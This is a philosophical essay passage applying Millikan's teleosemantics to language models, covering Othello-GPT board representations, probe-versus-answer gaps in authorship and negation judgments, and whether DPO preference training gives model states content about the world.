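Suppose Black opens with C5. The board starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, so the new disc traps the one on D5 and turns it black. White has only E4 left and can reply with C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal because the disc on D5, between C6 and E4, is black.

It is White's turn, so the network should encode D5 as "yours". If a researcher changes this to "mine", the encoded board has a white disc on D5. C6 is then illegal, C4 and E6 are still legal, and White can also play B5, D3 or F5, each of which traps a black disc against D5. If the edit works as it did in the experiments, the model's predictions change to match. (The example is simplified, since Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has memorised the first few moves of the game.)

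One candidate consumer is the later layers that compute which moves are legal. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that found neurons whose activity follows the trapping rule, concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Training kept these neurons because they raised the scores of legal moves, which they did when the encoded discs matched the position. For these layers, the content of the state for D5 is that D5 holds one of the opponent's discs. The layers have to combine this state with the states for E4 and C6 before they can raise the score of C6, so it doesn't direct them to any particular move. It is therefore closer to pure description than a word2vec embedding is.

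The final output step, which turns the last activation into a probability for each move, could also be the consumer. Training rewarded it for giving a high probability to the move that came next in the transcript. If it is the consumer, the state has to match the transcript, and the state's content is that the next move will be C4, C6 or E6.

In legal games the two contents are true together, but in a transcript with an illegal move, one can be true while the other is false. If a transcript begins "C5 F5", for example, White's move to F5 is illegal because the row of black discs beside it ends at an empty square, so the move traps no discs.

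| Encoding of D5 after C5 | Next move in the transcript | Content for the later layers | Content for the output step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yours" (unedited) | C6 | true | true |
| "yours" (unedited) | F5 | true | false |
| "mine" (edited) | C6 | false | false |
| "mine" (edited) | F5 | false | true |

When White plays F5, the unedited state is right about the board but wrong about the transcript, and the edited state is the reverse. One might object that the output step only produces probabilities, so a single surprising move doesn't make its input false. To meet this objection, we can imagine a collection of transcripts by players who misunderstand the rules and regularly answer C5 with F5.

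I think the later layers are a better candidate than the output step for the consumer of this state. The output step operates on a final activation that the later layers have computed from the encoding of D5. That activation may well represent what the transcript will contain. The proximate explanation of how the encoding of D5 helped produce good predictions is that the later layers computed the legal moves from it, which they could do because it matched the board.

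The model also makes illegal moves on its own. Of 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues had it generate, 115 contained one. They also replaced a single move in legal games with an illegal one, either an occupied square, a square that trapped nothing, or one that would have been legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the activation at the replaced move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. On Millikan's theory, this doesn't show that the network represents moves as illegal. All the games in training were legal, so no later layer can have succeeded because a state matched the illegality of a move.

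### How much of the board the later layers need

The later layers might need less than the whole board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models on Othello transcripts and then to output the full board. Many of the resulting boards had wrong discs but allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. In another test, after brief training on arbitrary labels for boards, the models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. Perhaps, then, the content of the whole encoding is only that the position allows C4, C6 and E6.

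These tests measure what a model learns easily in further training, whereas the probes and edits concern the original network, which encodes nearly every square. A disc in a far corner may not affect the next move, but the state for that corner belongs to a family of states whose match with the board has mattered on many other turns. The mapping rule gives that state a content, as it does for a bee dance at an angle no bee has used before. Vafa and colleagues' results would be more damaging if the network encoded some squares accurately only when those squares affected the next move.

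Late in the game, the later layers sometimes don't seem to need the encoded board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet edits to the encoded board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A consumer can have the function of using a state even if it can do its job another way, much as a bee can find flowers without following a dance.

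### Is a layer a consumer or a link in a chain?

The later layers pass the four tests. Training shaped them, they respond differently to different boards, they succeeded because the encoding matched the position, and training adjusted them together with the earlier layers that produce the encoding. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training on prediction is similar enough to natural selection to give internal states functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that in limited domains such training may select for states about the world.

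But the tests may be too easy to pass. The philosopher Patrick Butlin objects that some things meet Millikan's conditions for representation without representing anything, giving a flintlock pistol as an example. Pulling the trigger strikes flint against steel, making a spark that ignites the powder. The spark has a producer and a consumer, and pistols have worked because sparks occurred when someone pulled the trigger. The theory therefore seems to imply that the spark represents that someone has pulled the trigger, unless we exclude the spark merely because it isn't biological.

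Butlin also discusses a biological case from Schulte. When a person's blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, which causes the kidneys to return more water to the blood. These causes explain the process completely, and adding that vasopressin represents high concentration doesn't improve the explanation. Someone could similarly object that in Othello-GPT the moves cause the activations and the activations cause the predictions, which leaves nothing for representation to explain.

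Schulte's solution is to require that the producer of a representation respond to various kinds of input that all indicate the same more distant condition, as vision does when it detects a predator from many angles. Othello-GPT's inputs vary in a similar way, because different transcripts, such as "F4 D3 C6 D6 C5" and "F4 D3 C5 D6 C6", can lead to the same board. The version trained on random games may well meet Schulte's requirement, but the case for the championship version looks weaker. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board.

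Butlin thinks that this condition excludes genuine representations, such as a honeybee's response to a flower's scent, so he looks for a condition on the consumer instead. The powder and the kidneys seem passive, whereas an ant that rushes towards an alarm chemical is an active system that can also run for other reasons. Butlin proposes that the smallest mechanism sensitive to the representation must be separate from the smallest mechanism that generates the behaviour, with neither being part of the other. In the ant, one mechanism detects the chemical and another moves the legs, whereas the part of the kidneys that responds to vasopressin belongs to the mechanism that retains water. Being able to produce the same behaviour in response to another input isn't enough, since a second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys wouldn't turn vasopressin into a representation. Butlin offers the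 separation of mechanisms as a sufficient condition for something with a producer and a consumer to be a representation, and leaves open whether it is necessary.

Whether a layer of Othello-GPT meets the condition depends on what counts as the behaviour. If the behaviour is the layer's own output, an activation in which C6 has a higher score, then the neurons that are sensitive to D5 also generate it, and the layer fails. If the behaviour is the model's choice of a move, the sensitive neurons are in the middle of the network and the step that turns scores into a move is at the end. The end-game results suggest that this final step can produce a legal move before the model has computed the complete board, which supports treating it as a separate mechanism. Butlin finds the same ambiguity in a region of the human brain that encodes the values of possible outcomes.

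The second reading fits Millikan's theory better, since training preserved the layer's response for its effect on the model's predictions. It also helps answer the complaint about explanation. A purely causal account would require tracing hundreds of numbers through the network for each edit. Someone who knows that the state represents D5 as the opponent's can predict which moves an edit will add or remove, even on boards that no game has reached. Describing vasopressin as a representation offers no comparable advantage.

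### Neurons as consumers

The consumer might also be smaller than a layer. The philosopher Rosa Cao, writing in 2012 about signalling in the brain, requires that a receiver be able to gain something from its environment by using the signals and have some flexibility in how it responds. Single neurons do poorly by this standard, so Cao concludes that signals between them are at best weakly meaningful and that only something like the whole organism can receive representations of the outside world.

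A single neuron in Othello-GPT is no better a candidate for the consumer. Training adjusts its weights according to the error of the whole network, so it wouldn't reinforce a neuron that detected trapped discs perfectly if the later layers ignored it. On Cao's view, the best candidate is the entire readout, the part of the network that turns the board encoding into a prediction. Treating the entire readout as the consumer needn't change what the encoding represents, because the readout still works by computing legal moves from the board.

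Peter Godfrey-Smith has also questioned whether the brain divides neatly into producers and consumers. In a 2014 paper on communication within organisms, he describes memory as a message from one stage of a system to a later stage of the same system. This description fits a transformer well, because when Othello-GPT processes the tenth move, its layers can draw on activations that the same layers computed for the first nine. The same weights can be the producer at one time and the consumer at a later time and still pass the cooperation test, so one doesn't need to find a boundary between two sets of neurons.

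### Is there a board beyond the text?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a difficulty for any claim that a model trained only on text represents something other than text. A correspondence between an internal structure and one in the world matters only if later processing is sensitive to the internal structure and the model's success depends on how well the two correspond. The edits to Othello-GPT establish the sensitivity. The second condition is harder to establish, because a model trained on prediction succeeds by predicting text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. The model would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would keep writing that.

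Williams replies that a correspondence with the world could still be an intermediate step towards predicting text. To test this, one would separately vary how closely the model corresponds to the world and to the statistics of text, and see which affects its success more.

Li and colleagues' unreachable boards come close to such a test. No training game passed through them, so the transcripts contain no statistics about how play continues from there, yet the edited model's predictions followed the rules almost perfectly. This favours a correspondence with the board. The test is incomplete because these boards have no real continuations against which to score the predictions. Ordinary boards do, and a false encoding would make the predictions on them worse. A model that encoded D5 as "mine" after C5 would assign probability to the illegal moves B5, D3 and F5, and would miss the legal move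 C6.

The board may have little to do with the physical world, however. A program generated the random games, and nobody placed any discs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines the state of the board by a convention that assigns each token to a square, together with a fixed rule that updates the position after each move. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The later layers need the encoding to match the position that follows from the moves under the rules. If someone read a transcript aloud and a friend put a disc of the wrong colour on a real board, the encoding would not become false. The encoding represents more than how often tokens occur together, but what it represents is an abstract position that the transcript determines.

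For the later layers, a state that encodes D5 as "mine" represents that, after the moves so far, D5 holds a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. If Black opens at C5 and captures the disc on D5, but the network still encodes D5 as "mine" on White's turn, that state is false. It is false even if the model correctly predicts that White will play C4 next.

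## Information a model encodes but its answers do not use

Changing the board encoded in Othello-GPT changed the moves it predicted, so a later part of the network was using the encoding. Researchers can also recover information from a network's activations that hardly affects its answers, or that shifts them in the wrong direction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied such cases in six open-weight language models. Post-training changed some of the models' answers considerably, but much of what the models encoded about a text stayed the same. If a state's content depends on its consumers, post-training could add or remove that content without changing the state.

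### Probes against answers

The models had between 4 and 12 billion weights. Laubrock compared each base model, the product of next-token training, with its post-trained version. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students had written the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model could have memorised them.

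Laubrock showed the model a text, asked who had written it and ended the prompt with a cue for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The model's score for the text was its log probability for "KI" minus its log probability for "Mensch". Laubrock also trained linear probes to predict the true author from the activations at the end of the prompt.

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a score separates two classes, regardless of the threshold. It is 0 at chance, about 1 if a random AI text outscores a random human text 76% of the time, and negative if human texts tend to score higher.

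The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The d′ values for the models' answers were mostly near 0 and often negative. On the same prompt, the post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change in d′ was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For example, Qwen3's d′ fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper segments, although OLMo 2's rose from −0.07 to 0.28 on the chats.

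A bias towards answering "Mensch" can't produce a negative d′, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Something typical of human texts must therefore have raised the scores for "KI". However, these values describe the models' probabilities, not the words they would have written. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model favoured the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging the truth of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on every base model reached the highest d′ that the test could measure, 4.54. The OLMo 2 base model's answers scored only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's scored −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

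### Where post-training made the difference

Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, one can build a working hybrid by stitching the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. The weights responsible for the change were therefore largely in the early layers. For negated statements, they were mainly in layers 9 to 16. Some hybrids scored higher or lower than both source models, so Laubrock treats stitching as evidence of where the responsible weights are, not of where the network computes the difference.

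Early layers process the question as well as the text, so stitching can't show whether fine-tuning changed the encoding of the text or the way the question draws on it. Laubrock separated these by patching, which replaces one version's activations with the other's at chosen positions in the prompt. The results for Apertus at layer 16 were:

| Activations replaced | Base model with fine-tuned activations | Fine-tuned model with base activations |
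|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Those of the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Those after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

At this depth, the activations for the question and answer cue accounted for all of the difference, while those for the text contributed almost nothing. Probes at the text positions also transferred well between base and post-trained models, losing on average at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth.

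Fine-tuning changed the encoding in some cases. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the change in layers 2 to 12. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed the encoding, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new version. The authorship judgments are a better example of a readout that changed while the encoded state largely stayed the same.

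### Does the base model need to know the author?

The information about authorship was easy to find. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and a probe on the average input vector, before any processing by the network, reached 1.48 on the chats. A language model has to encode the words of a text, and in these collections people and AI systems used different words. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that such correlations do not determine content. It also cites a proof that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and a property grows as models get larger.

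In a base model, the candidate consumers are the later layers, and training kept their responses because those responses improved next-token prediction. Style helps with this because formal words are more likely to follow formal ones. Authorship would matter separately only if it helped prediction beyond what style provided. That is possible, but one would then expect some state to mark AI authorship in every kind of text, and Laubrock found no such state. In the chats, a probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to mistake AI text for human text and vice versa, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It had apparently learned features of wording that go with AI authorship in news and with human authorship in chats.

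As far as this evidence shows, no consumer in the base model has succeeded because an internal state matched who wrote the text. On Millikan's theory, then, the model encodes information about authorship but does not represent authorship.

It is less clear whether the truth of negated statements has a consumer. A passage denying that Bokaro is in China probably continues differently from one denying that it is in India, so next-token training could have favoured later layers that respond to the difference. Two base models answered perfectly, which shows that their readouts could use the information. The experiments don't identify any consumer in OLMo 2 or Apertus that needed this information before fine-tuning.

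### The probe as an eavesdropper

A probe uses the authorship information even when the model's answers don't. It passes three of the four tests for a consumer, because training shaped it, it responds differently to different activations, and it succeeded because the activations matched the authors. It fails the cooperation test because researchers train it on a finished model, so its successes and errors have no effect on the activations. Similarly, a biologist can learn to find flowers by following bee dances, but the dances evolved to guide bees and would have the same content if nobody had studied them.

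For Millikan, a successful probe shows only that the producer's output could serve a consumer. If training a probe were enough to create content, a single activation would represent the author, the length of the text and anything else someone had labels for. Probes have a more direct role in some other theories. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the relevance of probes is easy to understand if representing something means carrying information about it.

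A tool that monitors a finished model by reading its activations would be an eavesdropper for the same reason. It would start to qualify as a consumer if developers trained models, or chose which ones to keep, based on whether the tool could interpret their activations correctly.

### When the answers run backwards

If the activations typical of AI texts meant "an AI wrote this", they would be true whenever an AI text produced them, even if the model then favoured the answer "Mensch". The error would be in the readout, just as a bee's dance doesn't become false when another bee flies away from the place it indicates.

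There is little reason to think that the inverted readout gives the activations the opposite content, "a person wrote this". A consumer fixes content through its successes. This readout's answers were worse than chance, and nothing suggests that it ever succeeded because the activations matched human authorship.

The activations seem to represent something other than authorship. Laubrock found that after post-training, most of the models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI authorship in the chats, but the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students'. A state can correctly represent that a message contains long words and still lead to a wrong answer about its author.

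The negated statements show how this can happen. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe got them backwards, apparently because its direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". A state that represents that Bokaro and China don't belong together is true, but answering "False" because of it is right for "The city of Bokaro is in China" and wrong for "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers to individual statements followed this direction.

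The models may still have a false representation closer to the answer. Laubrock suggests, but could not test, that they have an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, which fits earlier chatbots. If training rewarded the answer "KI" for formal texts when formality was a good sign of AI authorship, a state at the answer cue might now represent that an AI wrote the text. That representation would be false when a student wrote the formal message, just as the frog's signal is false when a lead pellet triggers it.

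In Laubrock's view, these models' answers differ from what they represent, which is a worry for anyone assessing their honesty. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified chat messages, including some they had written, and labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI. This doesn't show that they knew those messages were AI-written. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that information in a model counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Information about authorship doesn't meet this standard if it leaves the model's answers at chance or makes them systematically wrong.

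### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input. The criteria apply relative to a task the researcher specifies.

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
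- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to show that an activation carries information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers alter the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while disturbing other information as little as possible. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the information counts as used. To test for misrepresentation, they take an input that the model gets wrong and move the activation towards the true label. In Harding's example, a model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the encoding to a noun should make the model more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

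The inverted authorship judgments fail both tests. Removing the authorship information should improve the answers, by bringing a negative d′ closer to 0, so the information affects the answers without counting as used for the task. When Laubrock shifted Gemma 3 12B's activations for the chats towards those typical of AI texts, which should have corrected the answers, the model moved towards "Mensch" instead. Laubrock regards this as a consistency check, because a shift at the last position largely restates the difference already visible in the answers. The activations therefore don't represent authorship for this readout under either Harding's tests or Millikan's theory.

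Harding's criteria and Millikan's theory can give different results in other cases. Harding's use criterion concerns what a system does now, on a task the researcher has chosen, so a model could satisfy it on its first attempt at the task. Millikan requires a consumer whose past successes depended on a match between the representation and the world. She expects a working producer to supply information but does not define content by it, and her notion of function already allows for error, so she does not need a separate requirement for it. Harding names Millikan's theory among the accounts the criteria are meant to suit, and does not offer them as a rival theory.

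*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the scheme's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it and objects that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general. Millikan's theory partly avoids this objection, because a consumer's function comes from its history, not from a researcher's choice of task.

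Millikan's theory also helps with a problem about error that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose a network judges whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both, but it treats one particular mismatched pair as matching. We could say that the network misrepresents that pair, or that it makes no mistake because it perfectly follows a more complicated rule that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule may be preferable because it predicts better, or because the larger system treats the deviation as an error and tends to correct it. Millikan's theory can add a historical reason. If training kept the network's responses because they corresponded to whether the items were the same, the simpler rule explains the network's successes without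 the exception.

### What correct labels add

Laubrock tested the effect of labels directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of who had written a German news article. In one version the labels were correct and in another they were random. The values of d′ were:

| Texts judged | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
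|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgments of news and textbook summaries but made their judgments of the chats worse than chance. Probes at the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. To see what the answers depended on, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the base model and applied it to the 300 chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels and at 0.04 with those of models fine-tuned on random labels. Fine-tuning seems to have made the answers depend on something the base model already encoded.

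The new readout is a consumer of that encoded state, and it has a suitable history. It responds differently to different texts, and training preserved its responses because they matched who had written the articles. For this readout, the state therefore represents that an AI wrote the text.

One could instead say that the state represents wording typical of AI news, which would make it true of many of the chats the model misjudges. This choice resembles the one between food and small, dark, moving things in the frog case. Responding to wording reduced the training penalty only because wording correlated with authorship, so Millikan's theory favours authorship as the content, whereas a theory based on what the producer responds to would favour wording. The state may also continue to represent wording for the layers that predict text, just as one word vector can have different contents for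 word2vec and for a search engine.

Another version of the experiment used labels based on a stereotype, with the more formal half of both the AI and the human articles labelled "KI". A readout trained on these labels succeeded when its answer matched the text's formality, so the state's content is that the text is formal, even though the answer is "KI". With random labels, no property of the text could explain success, so the readout gave the state no new content. But training on random labels also reorganised the activations at the answer position, so a change there is not by itself evidence of new content.

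The cooperation test is harder to apply here because the encoding existed before the new readout and hardly changed to suit it. If Laubrock had frozen the encoding and trained only the readout, the result would have been much like a probe. But the fine-tuning could adjust every layer, so it could have changed the encoding if that had reduced the penalty. This is a weaker case of cooperation than Othello-GPT, in which training built the encoding and its consumers together.

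Ordinary post-training may have produced a consumer for the model's representation of whether negated statements are true in a similar way. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. We can't tell from the search which examples improved the answers, and tasks such as mathematics may have contributed.

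Labelled examples can also help without any change to the weights. When Laubrock put 16 in the prompt, the Gemma 3 4B base model's d′ on the chats rose from −0.21 to 0.48. Harding leaves open whether this kind of learning can give a system a new function. Millikan's account of derived functions suggests that it can. If training favoured a mechanism for adapting answers to examples in the prompt, the temporary readout inherits a function from that mechanism, just as a chameleon's new pattern inherits the function of hiding the animal.

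For the readout trained on correctly labelled news, the model's state typical of AI-written articles represents that an AI wrote the text. If a student writes a chat message whose wording puts the model into that state, that state falsely represents that an AI wrote the message.

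## An answering policy trained on preferences for accuracy

When Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on correct labels, the model gained a readout for one narrow question, whether a person or an AI had written a text. In the final 2026 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine post-training with a much wider scope. Judges rank a model's answers only by how truthful they are, and developers then train the model on these rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO). The consumer here is the output policy, the model's learned way of choosing its next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if training kept some of the model's internal states because they helped it give true answers, those states are about the world and not only about text.

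### How DPO uses the rankings

Each training example consists of a question *x*, an answer *y*<sub>w</sub> that the judges preferred, and an answer *y*<sub>l</sub> that they rejected. The developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss on one example is

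−log σ( β [ log (π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)) − log (π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)) ] ).

Here σ is the function word2vec uses to turn a dot product into a probability, and β is a positive number the developers choose.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains where the formula comes from. Suppose that every answer had a numerical reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the model had to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the reference model. The best policy would multiply the reference probability of each answer by e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup>, then divide by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

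*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log (π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

In a common model of preferences, the probability that judges prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two rewards. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the judges' actual choice.

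Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". The reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.40. Training begins with an exact copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0. If training then raises the first log-ratio to 2 and lowers the second to −2, with β at 0.1, the figures are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
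| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| β times the difference in log-ratios | 0 | 0.4 |
| σ of that number | 0.5 | 0.599 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.513 |

With β at 0.5, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.127, leaving much less to gain by moving further from the reference model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It would also be 0.513 if the log-ratios were −1 and −5, which would make both answers less likely than before. An example therefore records which of two answers the judges found more truthful, not whether either was true.

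### Why the consumer is the policy

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on the judges' preferences and then uses its scores to train the language model. DPO omits the reward model and trains the policy on the preferences directly, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so the consumer in this case can't be a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reward in that subtitle is calculated from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, without a second network that takes in the policy's states.

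The judges aren't consumers of those states either. They read the model's answers, not its activations, and they may have finished ranking before the training began. They are a source of selection, because their rankings determine which responses the training strengthens.

The output policy does well on the four tests. Training shaped it, it chooses different words in response to different states, and it succeeded when those states matched something that made the right answer more likely. DPO also adjusts every layer to reduce the same loss, so the policy and the producers of its states developed together. But the policy, taken as the whole route from text to token, includes the producers. It makes more sense to treat the earlier computations that encode which city is the capital as the producer, and the rest of the policy, which uses that encoding to choose words, as the consumer.

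### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between the proximate and ultimate functions of a model's states. The proximate function of every state is to help the model assign probabilities to tokens. A state can also have an ultimate function, which it performs by means of the proximate one. Similarly, the immediate job of a frog's tongue mechanisms is to shoot out the tongue, and by doing so they feed the frog. The functions of a language model's states may therefore concern more than tokens, even though the model produces only tokens.

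The rankings could give a state such an ultimate function as follows. Suppose one state before DPO corresponds to a country's most famous city and another to its capital. For France, both lead to "Paris", so a ranking can't distinguish them. For Australia, the first leads to "Sydney" and the second to "Canberra", and for Turkey, the first leads to "Istanbul" and the second to "Ankara". Each time the judges prefer the true answer, training strengthens the second state's effect on the policy and weakens the first's. The second state has kept its influence because it matched the facts about capitals.

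Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a 2026 blog post that when training selects states for producing more accurate answers, the conditions for success depend on how the world is. They also require the states to carry information about the world, which is close to Millikan's expectation that a working producer has some connection to what its representations are about. A text-only model gets this information from people's writing. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way, but they also perceive many things for themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model's complete dependence on people's reports is a substantial difference.

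A model that often invents facts can still have states whose function is to match the facts, just as a frog's states can keep their function even if most of its strikes miss. But the argument requires accuracy to have played a part in the selection, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to subjects on which it did. They think training for helpfulness and harmlessness also involves the world, because advice helps or harms people only through its actual effects, but they regard factual accuracy as the clearest case.

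The resulting content seems mainly descriptive. The state for Canberra leads to "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital, and to some other word when the user asks for an Australian city that isn't the capital. The policy has to combine the state with the request to choose a word, so the state alone doesn't direct it to write any particular word.

### Can a small stage of training make the difference?

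Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that a model trained only to predict text lacks the kind of function that this theory requires. A model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and would probably do it very well. But Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a "relatively marginal procedure", could be what gives a model's states content. Pre-training usually takes the most time, money and computing power, and Grindrod credits it with the abilities that led people to ask about meaning at all. GPT-3, for example, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it. (Grindrod does think that a model's sentences can be meaningful, but because of the language they belong to.)

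Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. Very simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive results without any such states. A small amount of training can change what counts as an error even if it adds little to the model's abilities.

On Millikan's theory, this reply is right. The function of a state depends on why some process kept it, not on how much computing power the process used. The small share of labelled examples in Laubrock's experiment was enough to create a new consumer. DPO may likewise preserve a state that pre-training built, and on the theories that deny that emu wings have the function of flight, function depends on recent preservation. But this argument applies only to states that the rankings might have weakened. If no question in the training data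 touched on a subject, a state about that subject can get a function only by belonging to a wider family of states.

Grindrod's premise has also become less secure since 2024. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources now needed for complete post-training at the frontier to those needed for pre-training at the start of 2023. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, so for 18 months the gains came from post-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that 85% of the computing power for its Composer 2.5 model went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of another company's open model. That figure may include additional next-token training, which Cursor also used to develop the previous version of Composer.

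Other work suggests that pre-training should still receive more compute. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best division of a fixed compute budget among pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gives pre-training the largest share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that a small budget is better spent on extra pre-training, but that reinforcement learning's share should grow as the budget grows.

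Post-training is therefore no longer marginal, at least for the leading models. But much of its growth seems to have come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks long reasoning trained in this way has probably sped up AI progress in general. This weakens Grindrod's claim about post-training as a whole, but it doesn't show that preference training for factual accuracy has become more important. Verifiable rewards may even provide a better case for content beyond text than DPO does, because nobody has to judge each answer, whereas the model in the DPO example learns about truth only through the judges.

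### Truth or the judges' beliefs?

Judges can rank answers only by what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues on teleosemantic grounds that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that these models have access to truths only through the people who write the training text and give the feedback, and that those people can distort the truths.

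Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, goes further and argues that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. A frog that strikes at the wrong things goes hungry, so the world its states represent also selects those states. In a language model, the selection comes from a rater instead. She compares a text with her own beliefs, and the only effect on the model is an adjustment to the probability of similar texts. For Cojocariu, teleosemantics is plausible for animals because they are already in direct contact with what they represent, and it doesn't apply to a system that lacks this contact.

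Cojocariu illustrates the point with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use words such as "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

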